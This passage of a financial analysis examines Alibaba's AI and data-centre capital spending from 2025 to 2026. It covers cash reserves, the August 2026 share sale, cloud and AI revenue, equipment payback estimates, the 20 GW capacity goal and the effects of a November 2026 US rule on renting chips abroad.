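Alibaba could probably have paid for its data centres in fiscal 2026 if it had stayed out of the delivery war. With operating cash flow at its fiscal 2025 level, it would have had about RMB41 billion left after investing. In the six months to September 2026, however, half of the fiscal 2025 operating cash flow would have left it RMB36 billion short. Half is a generous estimate for those months, because the December quarter, with its shopping festivals, brought in nearly half of the operating cash in fiscal 2026. At the latest rate of capex, then, ending the delivery losses would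 not be enough to make free cash flow positive.

Management expects one-hour delivery to generate cash by fiscal 2028 and make a profit in fiscal 2029. HK01 reported that management expects the whole group to have positive free cash flow in the second half of 2028.

### Reserves, debt and the share sale of August 2026

Alibaba held RMB573.9 billion in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September 2025, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba profit slumps as investment in instant retail and AI widens*. The total fell to RMB520.8 billion by March 2026 and RMB474.5 billion by June, then rose to RMB487.9 billion by September 2026.

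Alibaba's reserves rose because it sold shares in August, raising about RMB68 billion after costs. In the same quarter it had a free cash outflow of RMB34.5 billion and was due to pay a dividend of about $2.5 billion, or RMB17 billion. Without the sale, its reserves would have been about RMB420 billion.

Alibaba also has debt, so its reserves overstate what it could spend freely. Toby Xu put net cash at $30.7 billion (about RMB208 billion) at the end of June 2026, according to StatementDog. That is 45% less than the RMB378.5 billion at the end of 2024, and it implies debt of about RMB266 billion. Xu also put net cash at 46.5 billion excluding debt due in more than five years. The transcript gives that figure in yuan, but it must be in dollars, because excluding debt cannot lower net cash. About two-fifths of the debt was therefore not due until after mid-2031.

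Alibaba didn't borrow more to finance its spending in the September quarter. *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, gives net cash of $32.9 billion at the end of that quarter, which implies that debt was almost the same as in June.

Falling profits had already raised Alibaba's debt relative to its earnings. In November 2025, MNI's *EM ASIA CREDIT*, a note for bond investors, judged the company's results negative for its credit. Gross leverage, the ratio of total debt to yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, had risen from 1.2 to 1.7 in one quarter. Those earnings had fallen 64% from a year earlier, so the ratio would have worsened even without new loans. Rating agencies still placed Alibaba in the single-A range, well above the level at which a bond counts as risky, though one had a negative outlook.

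On 23 August 2026, three days after reporting record quarterly capex, Alibaba announced an HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) share sale. It sold 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each to investors outside the United States. The price was 8.4% below the last close, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba Plunges After Unveiling USD10.2 Billion Share Placement Plan* (2026). Alibaba expected to keep about HK$79.7 billion after costs. It had not sold shares this way since it listed in Hong Kong in 2019.

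Alibaba said it would put all the net proceeds of its $10.2 billion share sale into "full-stack" AI, its term for everything from chips and data centres to models and apps. The money could pay for some research as well as infrastructure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba is raising $10.2bn and spending all of it on AI*, reports that Alibaba called the sale the largest of new shares by a company already listed in Hong Kong. Alphabet, another hyperscaler, had raised $85 billion in equity earlier in the year.

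Alibaba had reason to sell new shares even with RMB474.5 billion in reserve. At the pace of April to September 2026, its free cash outflow would have used up June's net cash in about 16 months. Alibaba also never has to repay money raised from new shares.

The sale of new shares hurt existing shareholders. By late morning on 24 August, Alibaba's stock had fallen 9.5% to HK$111.30, below the price of the new shares. Judging by its dividend, Alibaba had about 19 billion shares, so the drop cut its market value by roughly HK$220 billion, nearly three times what the sale raised.

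Dilution explains little of the fall. The new shares increased the share count by just under 4%, and Alibaba received cash for them. If investors valued that cash in full, the discount should have cost existing holders only about 0.3%. Even if they thought Alibaba would waste all of it, the loss should have been less than 4%. The rest of the fall probably happened because investors reassessed the whole programme, since a company that sells shares at a discount may expect to spend more, or wait longer for its returns, than they had assumed.

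Alibaba also has smaller sources of money. NDTV Profit reported that Alibaba sold its games unit, Lingxi, in August, and The Straits Times reported that T-Head confidentially filed for a Hong Kong listing in November. Customers who pay in advance for computing in effect lend Alibaba part of the price of the servers.

### AI revenue doubled in two quarters

AI-related product revenue rose from RMB9.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to RMB17.9 billion in the third, and cloud profit more than doubled. Profit in the table is adjusted EBITA, which already subtracts depreciation.

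| RMB billion | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related product revenue | 9.0 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Total cloud revenue | 41.6 | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Cloud profit | 3.8 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Cloud profit margin | 9.1% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Profit of AI labs and apps | Not separate | −13.9 | −10.5 |

The first column is not fully comparable with the others because Alibaba rearranged its accounts in the June quarter. It added T-Head to the cloud business. It also moved the teams that develop its models, the Qwen app and the workplace agent QwenWork from a large miscellaneous category into their own segment, AI Labs and Applications.

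The new arrangement makes the cost of AI easier to see, but it also makes the cloud business look more profitable. The cloud business sells access to Qwen, while the cost of developing Qwen appears in the other segment. Together the two segments lost RMB8.2 billion in the June quarter and RMB1.7 billion in the September quarter, when they were close to breaking even.

The labs' loss was still three times the RMB3.4 billion of a year earlier. Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) reports that Alibaba blamed greater investment in AI and the cost of answering Qwen users' requests. The loss had narrowed since the start of 2026, at first because Alibaba spent less on advertising the app, so it could widen again if Alibaba competes harder for users.

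In the September quarter, Alibaba's cloud business took in about RMB47 billion from outside customers and about RMB14 billion from Alibaba's own companies. When Alibaba's labs rent servers from the cloud business, the rent is revenue for the cloud business but a cost for the labs, so the group as a whole earns nothing from it.

Net profit is a poor guide to whether Alibaba can fund the plan or earn back its cost. It rose 213% in the September quarter to RMB64.4 billion, but Alibaba's interest and investment income was RMB73.3 billion, according to *Alibaba-Quartalszahlen überraschen mit 443% mehr operativem Gewinn* (2026). Most of the increase in that income came from higher prices for shares Alibaba owns in other companies.

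### The $100 billion target

In March 2026 Alibaba set a target for its investment to produce RMB690 billion (about $100 billion) of yearly cloud and AI revenue from outside customers within five years. It also aimed for a long-run profit margin of 20%. Morningstar, an investment-research firm, notes that the revenue target requires growth of more than 40% a year.

Alibaba has since moved ahead of that pace. It took in RMB47 billion from external cloud customers in the September quarter, or RMB188 billion at an annual rate. That revenue now has to grow about 37% a year to reach RMB690 billion in fiscal 2031, and it was growing at 64%. Not all of the RMB47 billion is likely to recur, though. About RMB10 billion falls outside Alibaba's measure of recurring revenue, which excludes sales of computing equipment.

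Morningstar thinks the revenue target is realistic and forecasts RMB656 billion for fiscal 2031. It is more cautious about profit, and doesn't expect a 20% margin until fiscal 2035. At RMB690 billion of revenue, a 20% margin would produce RMB138 billion a year in profit, compared with RMB100 billion at September's 14.5% margin. Either profit would have to be weighed against more than the RMB380 billion, because Alibaba would have to keep buying equipment to reach that revenue.

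### Does the equipment pay for itself in three years?

In August 2026 Wu told analysts that, at its current average gross margins, Alibaba could roughly break even on AI-related capital spending in three years. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. According to StreetSignal's *BABA EPS Q&A* (2026), he expected the payback period to fall to two and a half years or even two. Alibaba would shorten it by selling more high-margin model services, replacing purchased chips with T-Head's, and building data centres with partners or taking payment in advance.

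Alibaba's AI-related revenue is too low for the claim to hold. According to Wu, the company had spent RMB190 billion by the end of June. It spent another RMB50.5 billion in the September quarter, bringing the total to about RMB241 billion. To recover that in three years, Alibaba needs gross profit of about RMB80 billion a year. Its AI-related product revenue in the September quarter was equivalent to RMB71.7 billion a year, which would fall short even if those products cost nothing to run.

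But that test is too harsh because it includes spending on servers that may not yet have been installed. The next table includes only capex up to an earlier date and compares a third of it with the same AI revenue. The last column shows the gross margin, before depreciation, that AI products would need for a three-year payback.

| Equipment in service by September 2026 | Capex, RMB billion | One third of it | Gross margin needed |
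|---|---|---|---|
| Everything bought by September 2026 | 241 | 80 | 112% |
| Everything bought by June 2026 | 190 | 63 | 88% |
| Everything bought by March 2026 | 122 | 41 | 57% |
| Everything bought by December 2025 | 95 | 32 | 44% |

The margin that Wu's claim requires depends heavily on the delay between paying for a server and renting it out. A six-month delay requires a margin of 57%, which is conceivable for a business whose main cost is the machines themselves, but a three-month delay requires 88%, which is not conceivable. Alibaba says only that AI products have "significantly higher" gross margins than its cloud products on average.

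Other facts also support Wu's claim. On the same call, Xu made a narrower claim that servers with chips typically break even within three years. This excludes buildings, which last much longer. Some of the RMB241 billion also went to ordinary servers, and the revenue they generate isn't counted as AI revenue. Outside customers paid roughly RMB19 billion for other recurring cloud services in the September quarter, and part of that must have come from new equipment.

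Internal use is a weaker defence. The test doesn't count the work of servers that train Qwen or answer its users, because they add nothing to AI-related product revenue. But Alibaba still has to earn their cost back somewhere, and so far the labs lose money. The benefit may appear in the shopping business, where it would be very hard to measure.

AI revenue also comes from chips that Alibaba bought before the plan began. Alibaba spent RMB56 billion on capex in the six months before April 2025. Adding that to the spending up to March 2026 would raise the margin needed from 57% to 83%, which weakens Wu's case.

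Alibaba's AI revenue doubled between the March and September quarters of 2026, but in the same six months the spending Alibaba had to recover almost doubled too, from RMB122 billion to RMB241 billion. Revenue growth alone therefore doesn't show that the plan earns its cost. Revenue will catch up only if it grows faster than the total Alibaba has invested.

### A second test, using published profits

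The cloud segment's profits provide a check that doesn't depend on an unpublished gross margin. Between the June 2025 and June 2026 quarters, cloud profit rose by RMB3.2 billion and group-wide depreciation rose by RMB4.9 billion. If all the extra depreciation belonged to the cloud segment, its quarterly profit before depreciation rose by RMB8.1 billion, equivalent to RMB32.5 billion a year.

If new equipment takes about a quarter to install, the spending that produced this increase is roughly the RMB126.1 billion of capex in the year to March 2026, and the payback period is 3.9 years.

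This payback estimate could be too long or too short. Cloud profit is measured after deducting sales and office costs, but gross profit is not, so payback would be quicker by Wu's measure. Cloud profit has also risen since June, which would shorten payback too. On the other hand, some of the depreciation belongs to other businesses and some of the profit comes from sales within the group, so payback could be slower. Wu's three years is therefore plausible, but the published accounts suggest nearer four.

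The extra year matters because Alibaba expects a server to last about five years. A server that returns a third of its price every year for five years earns about 20% a year on the money invested, while one that returns a quarter earns about 8%, which is little reward for the risk.

Wu suggested that servers can last longer, and pointed to V100s, Nvidia processors that Alibaba bought in 2018 and still runs at full capacity. That is good evidence that old chips stay useful when computing is scarce, but not that they earn as much as they did when new.

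### What depreciation does to the sum

Wu almost certainly meant profit before depreciation, although accountants normally subtract depreciation on servers when they calculate gross profit. If he meant gross profit in that usual sense, his claim would be much harder to meet. Depreciation on RMB241 billion over five years is RMB48 billion a year, so AI products would have to earn RMB128 billion a year before depreciation to leave RMB80 billion after it. At that rate, they would recover the RMB241 billion in cash in under two years.

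Depreciation will reduce the cloud's profit either way. Alibaba spent RMB118.2 billion on capex in the June and September quarters of 2026. Spread over five years, that spending adds RMB5.9 billion of depreciation a quarter, two-thirds of the cloud's latest quarterly profit. Over three years, the shortest life Alibaba assumes for computers, it would add RMB9.8 billion, more than the cloud's profit. The actual charge will be somewhat lower because buildings depreciate more slowly. The cloud's margin has kept rising so far, but much of this depreciation has not yet appeared in the accounts.

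Wu's claim also relies on current margins, which come largely from servers that Alibaba bought at lower prices. In May, management said a new server cost more than twice as much as a year earlier. If such a server brought in the same profit as an old one, its payback would take six years instead of three, and it might wear out before then. Alibaba has raised its own prices, and the more expensive servers may do more work, which could shorten the payback. But a three-year payback on past purchases does not prove that the RMB67.7 billion Alibaba spent in the June quarter will pay back as quickly.

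### Why faster growth keeps cash flow negative

Wu said that, with a three-year payback, Alibaba could have positive cash flow if it kept growth below 33%. At that payback, equipment that cost RMB300 returns RMB100 a year. If Alibaba spends all of that on more equipment, its capacity grows by a third and no cash is left. With a payback of two and a half years, the same equipment returns RMB120 a year and the limit rises to 40%, the growth rate Wu named as the long-term aim.

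His calculation leaves out the cost of replacing equipment, which hardly matters while almost all of it is new. Once servers start to wear out after five years, Alibaba has to spend part of the cash on replacing them, and the fastest growth it can pay for falls to about 20% a year, or 29% with the shorter payback. The target for fiscal 2031 requires faster growth than either. To reach it on these figures, Alibaba would need a still shorter payback, longer-lasting servers, or money from its shopping business, lenders or shareholders.

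Wu said that holding growth down was "not our strategic choice" while AI was at such an early stage, so the outflow is partly deliberate.

### What investors and analysts made of it

Investors had become much more doubtful by November 2026. Alibaba's New York shares closed at $130.53 on 20 August, according to KrASIA, and at $83.31 on 19 November, a fall of 36%. Anyone who bought in the August share sale had lost about 28%. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* (2026) reported that the shares reached their lowest level since January 2025 the day before the November results. That erased all their gains since Alibaba announced its plan.

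AI spending was only one reason investors had turned away from Alibaba, and worries about Chinese consumers were another. Investors did not return, despite cloud growth of 53%. Adjusted earnings in the September quarter were RMB8.10 per New York-listed share, below the RMB11.16 analysts had expected.

The case against the spending is about the low prices of AI models as much as the plan's cost. Chinese companies still give many models away or charge very little for them, and NDTV Profit described Alibaba's release of its largest model, Qwen 3.8 Max, for free download as a return to the "race for users over profit". Alibaba says that free models bring customers to its cloud, and that it earns similar margins on its own models and other companies' models.

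KrASIA found that Tencent nearly tripled its capex in the June quarter and still increased its adjusted operating profit by 9.2%, whereas Alibaba's adjusted profit fell 30%. The difference reflects the strength of Tencent's other businesses more than the return on its servers, but it does mean that Alibaba had less room for a mistake.

Supporters point to the quality of the new revenue. Recurring cloud revenue from outside customers grew 67% in the September quarter, and *Alibaba-Quartalszahlen* takes this as a sign that companies increasingly run their daily operations on Alibaba's equipment. The same article notes that this argument is weakened by the fact that customers who pay by usage can use less. In November 2025, Morningstar cut its profit forecasts for the next few years by 5% to 7% but still judged the shares undervalued, because it left its longer-term estimates largely unchanged.

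Much of the disagreement is over how long computing will stay scarce. Wu cited an industry consensus that the shortage will last until at least 2030, by which time a server bought in 2026 would have paid for itself. If supply catches up sooner, computing prices will fall while the cost of the server stays the same. For a server with a three-year payback and a 57% gross margin before depreciation, a 20% lower computing price from the start would lengthen the payback to about 4.6 years, nearly the server's whole expected life.

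## September to December 2026: a larger target, new US chip rules and a possible cut

A month after telling analysts that Alibaba had spent half of the RMB380 billion, Eddie Wu announced a much larger goal. He told the company's annual cloud conference on 22 September 2026 that Alibaba Cloud would operate more than 20 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Eight weeks later the US government restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad, and Wu said Alibaba might have to lower the goal.

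### From about 5 gigawatts to more than 20

The 20 GW target includes capacity Alibaba already had. According to TMTPost's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*, it covers data centres that Alibaba Cloud operates. These could include data centres in rented buildings. The Business Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls* calls the target an ambition to "build" 20 GW, which makes it sound more like a construction plan than it was.

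Goldman Sachs and other banks put Alibaba's capacity at about 4 to 6 GW at the time. From there it would have to add 14 to 16 GW in a little over six years, or about 2.4 GW a year. For comparison, TMTPost notes that Amazon's cloud arm has added 3.8 GW in one year and that Microsoft plans to reach 38 GW by 2032.

Alibaba already had a goal for 2032. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reported that the company planned for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. If capacity grows in line with energy use and Alibaba had about 2 GW in 2022, that goal is equivalent to about 20 GW. Alibaba's accounts don't give its capacity, so the new target could be an increase or the old goal expressed in gigawatts.

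The 20 GW target is separate from the spending pledge, which runs until about March 2028. The target is due more than four years later and has no budget. UBS estimates that each new gigawatt of AI data centre needs about RMB100 billion of computing equipment. At that rate, the whole pledge would equip 3.8 GW. Equipping another 15 GW would cost RMB1.5 trillion, about four times the pledge, or RMB60 billion a quarter until the end of 2032. Alibaba has spent that much in only one quarter so far. Buildings and power supply would add to that, though ordinary servers would cost less per gigawatt than AI servers.

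Citigroup thinks 20 GW would support about $160 billion of yearly cloud revenue from outside customers by fiscal 2033, and UBS forecasts about $170 billion in 2032. Both figures imply that revenue would grow about 40% a year while capacity would grow only 21% to 29%, so each gigawatt would have to bring in more revenue than it does now.

Reports of the speech don't divide the 20 GW between China and other countries. The Business Times reported that part of the capacity depends on expansion in regions such as South-east Asia. On 17 November Caixin reported that Alibaba Cloud planned to build data centres around the world over the following year, with an emphasis on Hong Kong.

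### The US rule of 16 November

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released the rule on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November, though the public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

Under the earlier controls, a Singaporean firm could buy advanced chips and sell computing time on them to Alibaba. The new rule also covers the computing time. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (National Law Review, 2026). The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

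Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores almost 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the limit. Those chips and their servers would draw roughly one megawatt, a twenty-thousandth of 20 GW. A Chinese company could still rent a small research cluster under the limit, but training a leading model takes thousands of such chips.

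BIS also tried to close the obvious ways around the limit. Linked data centres that share work count as one, and access through an intermediary also counts. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. An operator that later starts serving Chinese companies needs permission to use the chips it already has.

Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, a period that ends on 17 February 2027 if the rule took effect on schedule. BIS will decide case by case, so it could let some of the business continue. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said what it will consider, or what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days run out.

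A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to reach buyers the US wants to exclude. American companies are exempt, however, if their suppliers report the shipments every month.

The rule also tightens controls on chip factories. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre processors unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. It has now removed two ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is Chinese or has a Chinese parent company, so the designer will generally need US approval.

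### What the rule means for Alibaba's plans

| Part of Alibaba's computing | Does the new rule affect it? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia processors rented abroad | Yes, above the 12 million limit |
| Alibaba's own data centres abroad | Yes, if they use advanced US-controlled chips, though buying them already required a licence |
| T-Head chips made in factories outside China | Yes, through the stricter treatment of Chinese designers |
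| Data centres in China | Very little, because shipping advanced chips there already required a licence |
| Ordinary servers, storage and buildings | Generally not |
| Systems that only recommend products or content | Exempt if they qualify and the parties file the details with BIS |

The rented processors matter most, although most of their rent falls outside the RMB380 billion. Losing them could raise Alibaba's capex if the company buys machines in China to replace them.

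The five-country provision affects Alibaba's landlords more than its own purchases. Alibaba runs data centres in Malaysia and has opened a facility in Brazil, but as a Chinese company it already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for them. A Malaysian landlord now needs one too, even if it has no Chinese customers. Alibaba's plans in the United Arab Emirates face a similar obstacle. BIS generally approves chip exports to that country, but The Legal 500 says this doesn't override the new limit on serving Chinese companies.

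The effect of the factory rules on T-Head depends on where its chips are made. Wu calls its supply chain domestic. If Chinese factories make the chips, the rules add little to the existing limits on chipmaking machinery, but they would make it harder for T-Head to use a foreign factory if Chinese ones could not produce enough.

Alibaba was also losing a way to buy chips for use in China. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reported that in the same week Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips there, although the Trump administration had approved some sales. Nvidia had taken a harder line after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

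### Slower growth and a possible cut

Alibaba reported its September-quarter results on 19 November, three days after BIS released the rule. Capex was RMB50.5 billion, 60% more than a year earlier but 25% less than in the June quarter. Toby Xu said the fall reflected purchasing cycles rather than a strategic retreat, according to am730's *次季經調整盈利遜預期 阿里吳泳銘：AI成雲業務收入支柱*. UDN's *阿里Q3賺翻淨利躍增2.1倍…擴大AI建設 自由現金淨流出擴大* attributes the year-on-year rise to more computing capacity, more expensive chips and CPUs for AI agents. In August, Xu had warned investors not to project a year's spending from one quarter, as 李 reported in *阿里电话会：AI年化收入突破495亿，平头哥芯片下半年将持续放量，Capex投入三年内回本*.

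On the call, Wu said that major changes in computing policy in various parts of the world would affect Alibaba's data centres. TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports his preliminary assessment that the 20 GW target might come down and capex might fall somewhat. He gave no new figure for either. He also said Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese-made computing and its suppliers, and that 2027 and the first half of 2028 would be its largest sustained period of investment.

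Alibaba could cut capex and still invest a record amount if it had planned an even steeper rise and now expects to spend less than planned, but more than in 2026. The cuts could also come mostly after mid-2028. Alibaba hasn't published a yearly capex plan to measure a cut against.

Wu expected cloud revenue to grow 30% to 45% in the next fiscal year, which runs from April 2027 to March 2028, compared with 53% in the September quarter. 陈's *阿里巴巴：国产算力进度超预期，2028年阿里云将恢复50%以上增长* (2026) reports that he thought growth would return to more than 50% in 2028 as Alibaba installed more Chinese chips. The range is provisional. Eastmoney's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正在评估算力出口规则对海外云业务的影响* (2026) reports that Alibaba still needed time to assess how the rule would affect its overseas cloud business.

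Wu kept the target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue in fiscal 2031, with a margin above 20%. The slower year doesn't rule it out. If external revenue grew only 30% in the first year, it would then need to grow about 39% a year instead of about 37%, still well below the rate Wu forecasts for 2028. But that forecast depends on chips that T-Head has not yet produced in large numbers.

Wu expected the whole group's cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, just after the period of heaviest investment. In the results announcement, Xu promised "disciplined investments" with a focus on the return on capital (Alibaba, 2026). Lower capex would help cash flow at first, but fewer new servers would mean less revenue later.

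### More of the plan rests on T-Head

Alibaba expects T-Head to supply most of its new AI computing after 2027 and will invest heavily to expand production, Caixin reported. Wu told analysts that the next Qwen model was already training on T-Head's chips, and that Alibaba would do most of its model training on them in 2027 and 2028. Two new chips, the V900 and J900, would enter mass production in those years, according to HK01.

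That is a large change from September, when Goldman Sachs estimated that T-Head supplied about 10% of Alibaba Cloud's computing power and had a medium-term target of 50%. If those shares also held for electrical power, T-Head's chips would have to go from using about half a gigawatt to using 10 GW in a 20 GW network. More efficient chips could do the same work with less power, but T-Head would still have to increase output many times over.

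The V900 should help if it arrives on time. Alibaba says the chip has three times the computing power of the M890 and will enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027. Its 216 gigabytes of memory, more than Nvidia's B200 has, let it hold more of a model but do not determine how fast it runs. TMTPost notes that Alibaba did not publish the chip's absolute speed, power use or manufacturing yield, or any independent tests, so its claim to have China's most powerful AI chip is its own assessment.

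Wu said that Alibaba's long-term infrastructure plan had always been based on T-Head's chips and that progress had beaten management's expectations. A US rule aimed mainly at rented Nvidia processors could still threaten the 20 GW target, probably because customers at the overseas sites may want Nvidia's chips and because T-Head's new chips may not be available in volume soon enough. Wu thought 2027 and 2028 might be the years when computing was scarcest in China, and iFeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) describes a gap in supply before T-Head's new chips reach large-scale production.

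Money alone may not close that gap. Fong, a Hong Kong technology commentator, wrote after the results that manufacturing, packaging and software were still serious obstacles for in-house chips. CNA reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected all Chinese companies to have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. T-Head may therefore have to compete with other chip designers for the same factories.

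### Analysts disagree about the damage

JPMorgan's analysts expected the smallest direct effect. They estimated that AI services sold abroad brought in less than 10% of Alibaba's cloud revenue, which would be under RMB6.1 billion in the September quarter. But the estimate doesn't cover what Alibaba rents abroad, so it leaves out the harm to Qwen if training takes longer.

Matt Maley of the brokerage Miller Tabak was more worried about that kind of harm. He called the rule "an important setback" and thought Alibaba would take longer to build products that could compete with the best American technology. Nomura was cautious about the rule's overall effects, but thought Alibaba and ByteDance would cope better than independent AI developers because the two companies already had GPUs and had more money.

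Mizuho expected the rule to limit Alibaba's computing and slow its cloud growth in fiscal 2028, but called this a delay that did not change the case for the shares. It thought scarce computing might even support prices and margins. iFeng reports that Mizuho raised its price target for the New York shares from $200 to $205 on the day of the results, when the shares closed at $83.31.

Wu's forecast gives a rough idea of the possible loss. If the cloud business grows 30% to 45% in the next fiscal year instead of 50%, its revenue will be 3% to 13% lower. Growth might have slowed anyway, because 50% is harder to sustain as a business gets larger. Still, a 13% loss would be more than JPMorgan's estimate of all overseas AI revenue, so the larger risk is probably that Alibaba cannot install enough computing capacity to serve customers at home.

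The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that remote access to chips abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. On that estimate, losing even part of this access would leave Chinese companies competing for more of the chips available at home. Tencent's Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", so Alibaba may not lose much ground to its Chinese rivals.

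Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose after the forecast and were up 2.4% by mid-morning on 20 November, while the Hang Seng Tech index of Chinese technology companies was down 3.9%. Alibaba's shares had fallen for nine days in a row before the results, so investors may have expected worse.

### How large a cut would break the pledge?

Alibaba had spent about RMB241 billion by the end of September 2026, if the plan began in April 2025 and nearly all of the group's capex counts. That leaves about RMB139 billion for the six quarters to March 2028, or a little over RMB23 billion a quarter.

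| Average capex per quarter, October 2026 to March 2028 | Change from September 2026 quarter | Total by March 2028 | Share of RMB380 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB67.7 billion (June 2026 quarter) | +34% | RMB647 billion | 170% |
| RMB50.5 billion (September 2026 quarter) | 0% | RMB544 billion | 143% |
| RMB40.4 billion | −20% | RMB483 billion | 127% |
| RMB31.7 billion (the pledge's even pace) | −37% | RMB431 billion | 113% |
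| RMB26.9 billion (lowest quarter since April 2025) | −47% | RMB402 billion | 106% |
| RMB23.2 billion | −54% | RMB380 billion | 100% |

Alibaba would miss the pledge only if it cut its quarterly capex by more than half and held it at that level for a year and a half. It has not spent that little in any quarter since it made the pledge. Even if quarterly capex fell back to the low it reached in early 2026 despite a queue of customers, the total would slightly exceed RMB380 billion.

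An earlier deadline would make little difference. If Alibaba meant the three calendar years to December 2027, it has five quarters left and needs to spend about RMB28 billion in each, 45% less than it spent in the September quarter. At that quarter's pace, it would reach RMB380 billion in early June 2027, and would meet the pledge even if it cut spending after that.

Wu's remark about record investment suggests a much higher total. Alibaba's capex averaged RMB48.3 billion a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. If it keeps spending at least that much each quarter until March 2028, the total will exceed RMB530 billion.

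A lower target for 2032 wouldn't necessarily put the pledge at risk either. If Alibaba cut the target from 20 GW to, say, 15 GW, it would still have to add about 10 GW to the 5 GW it probably has. At UBS's estimate, the equipment would cost RMB1 trillion, or about RMB40 billion a quarter to the end of 2032.

The more likely disappointment is that Alibaba spends the money but, because server prices have risen so much, gets less computing than it expected.
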